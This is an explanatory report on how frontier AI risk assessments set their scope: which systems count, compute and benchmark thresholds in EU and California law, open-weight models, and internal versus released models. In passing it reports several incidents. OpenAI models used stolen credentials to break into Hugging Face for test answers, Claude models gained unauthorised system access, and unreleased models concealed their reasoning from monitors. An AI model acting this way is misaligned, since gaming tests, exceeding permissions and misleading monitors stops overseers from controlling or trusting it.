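# What a frontier AI risk assessment covers: today's most advanced systems and more capable future ones

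## What the scope of a risk assessment decides

A frontier AI risk assessment is a study of the harm that the most advanced AI systems of its day could cause. AI companies write them about their own models, governments write them to prepare for summits and laws, and since 2024 an international group of scientists has published one for the field as a whole. Most assessments also cover future systems more capable than any that exist at the time of writing. An assessment's scope is which systems it covers, as of which date, how far into the future, and for which kinds of harm. A finding such as "current systems cannot do this" depends on all of these choices. To tell whether the finding still holds, a reader needs to know which systems it refers to and when the authors stopped collecting evidence.

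### The basic terms

General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks, while narrow AI performs one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Frontier AI is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. Artificial general intelligence is a separate term for a hypothetical system that would equal or surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks.

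The line between general and narrow AI varies between reports. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, an October 2023 discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, classed the image generator DALL·E 3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as narrow and left them out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both DALL·E 3 and the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI. It includes molecular models because developers can adapt a structure predictor to related work, such as predicting how proteins interact. An assessor who adopts the term "general-purpose AI" without the report's definition could therefore exclude a whole class of biological tools by accident.

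A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with what surrounds it, such as an interface, content filters, tools and a computing budget. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, illustrates the difference with GPT-4, a model, and the ChatGPT app, a system built on it. The same model can do more in one system than in another. By late 2023, programmers had built AutoGPT, a system that prompted GPT-4 to draw up a plan, split it into steps and carry them out with a web browser. AutoGPT was an AI agent, a system that takes long sequences of actions towards a goal with little or no human involvement.

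Capability is what a model or system can do, and how well, under given conditions. Propensity is how it tends to behave. Researchers infer capabilities from a system's outputs in many situations, so a test can miss abilities that a better prompt would have brought out. For example, some models had already been released when users found that telling them to think "step by step" improved their answers.

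According to the UK government, an AI system would actively reduce human control only if it were disposed to do so and capable enough to succeed against countermeasures. An assessor can therefore rule out the danger by showing that either condition is missing. For weak systems, a capability test is enough. Once systems are capable enough to succeed, the assessor has to show that they lack the disposition, which is harder to establish.

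A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Using a model to write malicious code, for example, is a hazard. The risk also depends on how many people try, how often safeguards stop them and how well their targets defend themselves. A test of the model's coding ability measures none of these. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) concluded that AI lacked the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. Under these definitions, much of what is called risk assessment is an assessment of capabilities and hazards with a judgement about risk added.

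### Present systems and their successors

The British definition of 2023 covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The word "today's" means that the category changes over time. The word "exceed" applies only to future models, because no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing one. Anyone who adopts the definition therefore has to study both the systems that exist at the date of writing and the more capable ones that may follow.

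The government arranged its discussion paper accordingly, describing first what frontier AI could do, then how its capabilities might improve, and then the risks. The parts on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons repeated this sequence, with separate passages for current and projected capabilities. Officials judged that current models gave cyberattackers limited help because the models often made things up, but that later systems might carry out attacks on the internet by themselves.

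That happened less than three years later. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, were taking an internal cybersecurity test. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, they acted on the internet without being told to and used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, to look for the test answers. The incident shows what a study confined to the systems of 2023 would have left out, though one success does not vindicate forecasting in general.

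The UK government set a different scope for the summit itself than for the discussion paper it wrote for the event. *AI Safety Summit*, the government's introduction for participants, included some narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, on the grounds that nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be. It focused on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international and domestic processes. The discussion paper, issued the same month, did discuss bias and jobs.

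### The scope of the international reports

At Bletchley, the participating countries agreed to support an international scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. In the interim edition of May 2024, 75 experts considered only general-purpose AI "at least as capable as today's most advanced" systems, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The experts said they left out narrow AI because time was short and because general-purpose AI was advancing fastest and its risks were the least understood.

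The January 2025 edition, by 96 experts, kept nearly the same wording but made the inclusion of future systems explicit. Bengio describes the focus as the most advanced general-purpose systems "at the time of writing", together with "future systems that might be even more capable". The examples changed to GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The experts considered evidence published before 5 December 2024, less than two months before the report came out in January. In that time, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. On one of the reasoning tests, it performed at a level that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front asking readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished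 writing.

Later in 2025 the team added shorter updates between the annual editions. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained the decision with figures from that year. The best systems had gone from about 5% to about 25% correct on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days. The first update, in October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management in November, so the team had in effect assessed different parts of its subject as of different dates.

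After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second full edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They also removed the separate sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. They reasoned that careful analysis is worth most where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies were looking at the wider questions. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, covers seven domains, including human rights, the environment and child safety.

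"Emerging" is a slightly misleading label, because it includes harms that are already happening. The 2026 edition covers AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images, and harm from both is well documented. A risk that the edition omits is not necessarily small. A year earlier, the same series listed biased outputs among the well-established harms, and narrowing the scope did not retract that judgement. A government that used the 2026 edition as its only list of AI risks would miss bias because two panels have divided the work between them.

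Some risks also move from future systems to present ones between editions. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the news site Transformer about the new edition, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation.

### The evidence dilemma

The international reports justify looking ahead by what they call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may impose useless or harmful measures that are hard to remove. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed, and if a capability arrives suddenly, it may be too late for prevention. A purely reactive policy can achieve less the faster a risk emerges. Bengio gives the example of students using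 general-purpose AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

Biological weapons are the more serious case. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models posed this risk. The companies acted early, accepting that some of the precautions might be unnecessary.

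Researchers have raised two objections to giving future systems this much room. Some, whose views the UK government recorded in 2023, doubt that anyone can assess how plausible hypothetical scenarios are. Others say that focusing on a future loss of control distracts from present harms. The first objection is partly right about the evidence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, whereas there is strong empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media. This difference is a good reason to report the two kinds of finding separately, with different degrees of confidence. It is a weaker reason to leave out future systems, because policymakers who are told nothing about them will still have to assume something, most easily that nothing will change.

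The second objection is about priorities, and the evidence dilemma does not settle it. The dilemma is most serious for harms that are fast and irreversible. When a harm builds slowly and leaves time for correction, waiting for evidence is much less dangerous, so an assessor has less reason to spend pages on projections.

### Five things to fix in writing

Risk assessments cover one model, one developer or the whole field. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.7* (April 2026) covers one model; a system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's Risk Reports of February and August 2026 cover one developer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites these three documents and a system card for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, also from April 2026, so Anthropic documented at least two models between the two Risk Reports. The international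 reports cover the whole field, as does *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a 2026 study by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues for the World Internet Conference in Beijing.

Every kind of risk assessment needs a scope statement, which specifies what the findings apply to. The statement has five items, and the table gives each one for the 2026 edition of the international report.

| Item | What the authors must state | The 2026 edition |
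|---|---|---|
| Systems | Which AI counts, and how to recognise it | The most capable general-purpose AI, from language models to agents and predictors of molecular structure |
| Unit | One model, one developer or the whole field | The whole field, including both models and systems |
| Date | When the evidence stops, and for when the findings hold | Evidence published before December 2025 |
| Future | How far ahead the authors look, and by what means | To 2030, with trend projections, expert forecasts and four scenarios |
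| Risks | Which harms are in and which are out | Eight risks: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, labour market impacts and loss of human autonomy. Bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright are out |

The first row depends on a comparison with other models, so what it covers changes whenever a better model appears. Some laws set a numerical threshold instead. The date row needs separate entries for the evidence cut-off, after which the assessors considered nothing new, and the reference date, for which they mean their findings to hold. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced the edition on 3 February, about two months after the evidence cut-off. Readers who took the findings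 as true of February were assuming that nothing important had happened in December or January.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Their assessment covers the whole field, so the claim applies to every system and a single exception is enough to overturn it. In September 2026 the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, examined the Hugging Face break-in. The Hindustan Times reported Bengio as saying that three conditions for loss of control had all been present in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

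Whether the break-in contradicts the earlier finding depends partly on how "loss of control" is defined. The 2026 edition uses the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and people did eventually stop the intrusion. The UN panel's definition is broader and covers situations in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By the stricter definition, the February finding may still be correct, but as a guide to what AI agents could do by July, it was out of date within eight months of its evidence cut-off.

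## Deciding which systems count as the most advanced

A scope statement begins with the systems covered. It needs to define them more exactly than the 2023 British definition, which leaves open how close a model must come to the best one and how to measure the gap. Lawmakers and researchers decide which models count by comparing their capabilities with those of the leading models, counting the calculations used to train them, combining their results on several benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, or naming the developers covered.

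### Relative capability in EU law

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, such as testing models and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced models". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials expect this level to change as capabilities increase.

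A relative definition does not need a new numerical threshold as models improve, but someone has to establish what the leading models can do, and that depends on what other companies have tested and published. A model can also stop counting as one of the most advanced because a competitor has released a better one, even though the model itself is no safer.

Developers need to know their duties before they start training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, compares when different quantities can be measured. A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget, but can measure capabilities only once the model exists and effects on society only after release.

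Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. This is the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. An amending regulation took effect that day but left the obligations for general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

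A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, even if training has not finished. It may argue at the same time that the model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

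Officials can also add a model that used less compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives reach, scalability and scaffolding as examples of why such a model might pose systemic risk. Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Under the Act, one sign of reach is having at least 10,000 registered business users.

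California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" by fixed conditions rather than by comparison with other models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the conditions: the model must have general outputs, adapt to a wide range of tasks, and have used more than 10^26 operations in training on a broad data set. The definition would therefore exclude the best model in the world if its training used fewer operations, and would still cover a model that met the conditions but had fallen years behind.

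### What the compute figures mean

The thresholds are easier to judge when converted into hardware and training time. The Commission accepts the estimate C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of a chip and U is the share of that speed achieved in practice. For the H100, a widely used AI chip, the Commission takes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes that U is 50%. With these values, training on 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days and California's in about 230.

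For many language models, developers can instead estimate training compute, C, from the model's design, using the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data.

A fixed threshold can miss a leading model. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues, who were advising California, gave eight examples of frontier models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. The largest data set in the Commission's worked examples has 36 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training a model of that size on that much text would take 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12), or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, plus whatever later training added. So QwQ-32B may well be below the EU threshold, and it is probably far below the one that California adopted.

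The Commission tolerates a 30% error in estimates of training compute, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. Outsiders have difficulty checking the reported figures. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre published, includes a study of the problems of verifying declared and undeclared training runs.

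### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the compute used by the largest training run in the world at the time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites a historical growth rate of four to five times a year for the largest run. With fivefold growth, the largest run will reach ten times the threshold after log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. With fourfold growth, it will take about 20 months.

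Training methods also improve. If efficiency triples every year, developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same ability, and a tenth as much after about 25 months (log 10 / log 3 = 2.10 years). The table shows both trends, along with a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest run. All figures are in FLOP.

| Month | Largest run | Compute needed to match the best model of month 0 | Fixed threshold | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
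|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 17 | 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 25 | 3 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |

By month 25, the fixed threshold is both too low and too high. It covers models trained with about a thirtieth of the compute of the largest run, which few people would call frontier. It also misses new models as good as the best of month 0, because these now need only a tenth of the threshold compute. Raising the threshold in step with the largest run excludes the models that lag behind, but it also misses more models with the month 0 abilities. The threshold would then be almost 30 times the compute that those abilities require.

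Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers worry about new abilities that nobody has studied, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If they worry about a particular ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. Kumar and Manning similarly say that the case for a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier.

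Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or greater hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the figure, while more efficient hardware is an argument for raising it because it makes large runs affordable for more companies.

### How many models the thresholds cover

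Kumar and Manning forecast how many models regulators would have to deal with. They fitted their forecast to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. They assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided this training share among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in earlier years, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

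| Year | All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures for the fixed thresholds are running totals, while those for the relative threshold count only each year's releases, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. Subtracting one year's median from the next gives roughly 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The fixed EU threshold would therefore cover about three times as many new models in 2028 as the relative one, although the figures in the bottom row differ by a factor of eleven.

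Kumar and Manning also ran their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. But they had fitted it to data that included those years, so the result is weak evidence of how well it predicts. The database omits obscure models, so the true totals are probably higher. The number subject to EU law could be lower, because some developers never offer their models in Europe.

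The experts who led the work on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties for systemic risk. They explain this in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, and warn that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon fail to pick out only the most advanced models. Their proposed remedies included a higher threshold, a quick way to contest the presumption, and thresholds based on capabilities.

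If fifteen companies each released three models a year, they would account for 45 of the 48 new models forecast for 2028, so the chairs' assumption and the forecast could both be right. The assumption fails if many other companies pass 10^25 FLOP with models far behind the frontier.

The Commission has been slow to act on the warning. An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, it reported, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July, days before the Commission gained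 the power to fine developers.

California's law includes a way to keep its definitions from going out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) mentions annual updates to them. A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes a more modest arrangement, in which the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators on redefining whom the bill covers.

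### What training compute leaves out

Even an up-to-date threshold measures only the computing power used in training. Developers can also improve results by giving a model more computing power when it is used, so two systems with the same training compute may differ widely in what they can do. Bommasani and colleagues list the shift of computing from training to use as one reason training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability.

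A model can cross a compute threshold after its release, because later training counts toward the total. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run to the end of its use, including any further training by the developer. SB 53 also counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. But a model can gain a dangerous skill without crossing a threshold, because a short round of training on well-chosen tasks adds little compute.

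In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers need not count the compute that trained the teacher. If training took 2 × 10^26 FLOP for the teacher and 5 × 10^24 for the student, the student stays below the EU threshold even though the teacher's training compute was 20 times the threshold.

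Developers have to count the compute used to generate training data that they keep private. If a teacher model produces 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Once the data is publicly accessible, developers no longer count that compute, because it may be impossible to tell the data apart from other public text.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and should not be the only criterion. The EU's system is similar because officials can remove a model above the threshold or add one below it.

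### Composite benchmark scores

Testing what a model can do avoids much of this accounting. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, designed such a test for the Commission's research centre. They would test each model on existing benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, would then weight the benchmarks so that a few combined scores capture most of the differences between models. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reached a threshold based on a chosen reference model.

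Earlier research found that three components explained 97% of the variation in models' capabilities across benchmarks, which suggests that the exact choice of tests matters less than one might expect. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale.

Which systems count as the most advanced depends heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration and left the choice to the authorities. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and a threshold at its level would now cover many models far behind the frontier. Fixed benchmark scores become outdated just as fixed compute thresholds do, so the team recommends revising the benchmarks, thresholds and reference models every six months.

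Benchmark scores can be misleading because a developer who wants to avoid regulation can make a model underperform on purpose, and a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using private benchmarks to address the second problem. To limit the cost, they would skip the remaining benchmarks for models that do badly on individual ones. This is sensible for finding generally capable models, but it could miss a model that is weak at mathematics and dangerous in biology.

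### Lists of developers

For a study, as opposed to a law, the simplest method is to name the companies. Readers can see who is included, and the assessor needs neither compute figures nor test results. But the list depends on which companies its compilers have in mind. When the chairs of the EU code gave examples of the most advanced models in 2025, they named one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three of the eight examples in the California report came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

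Laws usually identify the developers they cover by some characteristic, such as revenue. California requires a published safety framework only from "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million as well as a model above the compute threshold. The revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but company size is a poor guide to danger, and Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of it. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees. A size test on its own would also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

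### Narrow but dangerous tools

The EU and California both regulate general-purpose models. In its guidelines, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that forecasts the weather or only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

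A biological design model, which proposes new proteins or genetic sequences, would usually fall outside the definition for the same reason, however dangerous its designs might be. California's requirement of general output has a similar effect. Lowering the compute thresholds would not include such a model, because it would still fail the generality condition. A threshold for biological models would be possible, but it would have to be set separately, because models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of training compute.

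By contrast, the November 2026 study for the World Internet Conference in Beijing defines frontier AI by capability, "in general-purpose or specialized domains", with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute. The definition includes agents, groups of agents and robots built on frontier models. Whether a system counts also depends on its tools, permissions and environment. So a leading protein-design model can count as frontier AI, and an existing system can become frontier AI when someone gives it new tools.

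This flexible definition suits a survey of the field, but it would be hard to enforce because a developer could not tell whether its own model was included. The definition also admits specialised models, which is slightly inconsistent with its description of the typical core of frontier AI as a foundation model with strong abilities across a broad range of tasks. An assessor can avoid the ambiguity by setting a separate frontier for each danger. The chapter on biological weapons would then cover the best biological design tools, and the chapter on cyberattacks would cover the best hacking tools.

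### Open-weight models behind the frontier

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Whether a compute threshold covers them depends on how they were made. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year, a model that matched the largest run of six months ago used about 45% as much compute as today's largest, well within Kumar and Manning's factor of ten. A model that caught up through distillation or more efficient training may have used far less. QwQ-32B, which the threshold probably misses in the calculation above, is an open-weight model.

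Assessors have good reason to include open-weight models even though they are weaker than the best closed models. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and suspend accounts. With an open-weight model, users can train away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. For many harms, a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the task. If both models are good enough, the open-weight one may pose the greater risk because it lacks these safeguards.

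EU law only partly reflects this. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. An open model that trails the frontier can therefore face lighter rules than a closed one of equal ability. The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

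The argument has limits. New abilities usually appear first in closed models, so an assessor who looked only at open-weight models would learn about those abilities late. Defenders may also have used the time before open-weight models catch up to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws with the help of stronger models. For the risk that a system might escape human control, the most capable model matters more than the most widely available one.

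An assessment of misuse should cover at least the strongest model and the strongest one that people can run without the developer's safeguards. The lag between them also helps assessors estimate when a dangerous ability will be available without safeguards. If a closed model acquires the ability in January and open-weight models are six months behind on that kind of task, assessors should expect this by about July.

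## Choosing to assess a model, a working system or a whole company

A frontier model exists in several forms at once. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. It then puts the finished model into products with tools and filters, while its own staff may use a version with fewer restrictions. An assessor can test one of these forms or study everything the company runs, and this choice can reverse the assessment's conclusion.

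### One model, several verdicts

Whether to assess a model, a working system or a whole company depends on the decision to be made. A developer can test a checkpoint to find out whether training can safely continue under current security. Testing the finished model without safeguards shows what thieves could do with stolen weights. The assessor has to test the working system, with its tools and filters on, to learn what a customer can do. A study of the whole company covers all the models in use there, what they can reach and how closely people watch them.

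Suppose a company classes a system as dangerous if it solves more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The company trains a model called Heron and gets the following hypothetical results.

| Unit | What the company tests | Tasks solved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Heron two-thirds of the way through training | 18 | Not dangerous; training continues |
| Finished model | Heron without tools | 41 | Not dangerous |
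| Model with tools | Heron as an agent, filters off | 67 | Dangerous |
| Public product | Heron as an agent, filters on | 4 | Not dangerous; release goes ahead |
| Whole company | Heron as staff use it, filters off, and an unreleased successor | 67 and 81 | Dangerous |

All five verdicts are correct, but each applies only to its own row. The score of 4 depends on the filters as much as on Heron, and it stops applying once someone steals the weights or switches the filters off. The score of 18 is a poor guide to the finished model, because the last third of training more than doubled the score.

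The company-wide study also needs facts that no test of Heron could supply. If staff run 200,000 agent sessions a month with the filters off and the company monitors 95% of them, 10,000 sessions are unmonitored. Monitoring 99% would cut that to 2,000 without any change to the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public and the testers were to get different systems built on the same model, so a single statement about Astra could not describe the risk of both.

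### What an assessment at release misses

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, often after their own staff have been using it for some time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects companies' disclosures about these periods. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

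The guide says the internal period has probably become shorter, citing three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5. This is weak evidence because, as the guide acknowledges, OpenAI may have tested the model internally for longer.

Some models never reach the public, or reach only a few customers. Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Delaney and colleagues expect companies to hold back more models as AI takes over more of their research, because a model that speeds up research would also help competitors.

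Internal models also tend to have more access than public ones. They may work on the company's training infrastructure, safety tests and security controls, and employees may use "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual refusals. A mistake or a hostile act can therefore do more damage inside the company than in a customer's chat window.

Harm can begin during testing, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was running the models without cyber safeguards to evaluate them, and an error in an outside firm's test environment had left them connected to the internet. An assessment of the public product, with its safeguards on, would not have covered these systems.

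### How far internal models are ahead

The best public figures on the gap come from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. It describes "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, but which the company had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use only (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

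The size of the gap depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, the strongest released model, on a composite capability score, which he equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so the scores do not simply follow general ability. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

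By November, people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI were describing a much wider gap. Axios spoke to more than two dozen of them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones, and that researchers had no reliable way to control their behaviour in internal tests. Some models concealed their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal and whether to continue training new ones.

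These accounts are anonymous and include no test scores, so they cannot show how many months separate the internal models from the public ones. The mathematical results are firmer evidence of ability because other people can check a proof without access to the model, although a proof shows only how good the model is at mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from an unreleased version of Claude, and an internal OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results.

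OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Anthropic's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If assessors look only at releases, a company can improve its record by withholding a dangerous model while its staff use it every day.

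### What the companies' frameworks cover

Frontier developers publish frameworks that set out when they will assess their models and what they will do about the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties. When it published the second in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the first "the foundation" of its approach. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. For Google DeepMind, the table uses a clause that Delaney and colleagues quote from version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*.

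| Company | Which models | At which moments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "All publicly deployed models", and internal ones whose risks "significantly exceed" those of models in earlier reports | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for large jumps in capability or risk |
| OpenAI | Models "deployed externally, and in some cases internally" | Before deployment; at the highest capability level, during development too |
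| Google DeepMind | Includes "high-stakes internal deployments" where the model might undermine human control | During such internal use |
| Meta | "Each closed or open Frontier AI release", with separate assessments of internal use | At release, after major changes, and regularly for internal use |

Anthropic's clause on internal models covers only the risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings and from automated research and development. An internal model with far more knowledge of biological weapons, but no more dangerous in these two respects, would not have to appear in a Risk Report until its public release. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier than any it has publicly analysed, but it may make that determination after its staff begin using the model.

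OpenAI's governance framework includes internal deployment only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Its Preparedness Framework goes further for the most capable systems. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An assessor who waited for the finished model could not tell whether OpenAI had safeguards in place during development, so assessors of "Critical" systems need to examine checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training.

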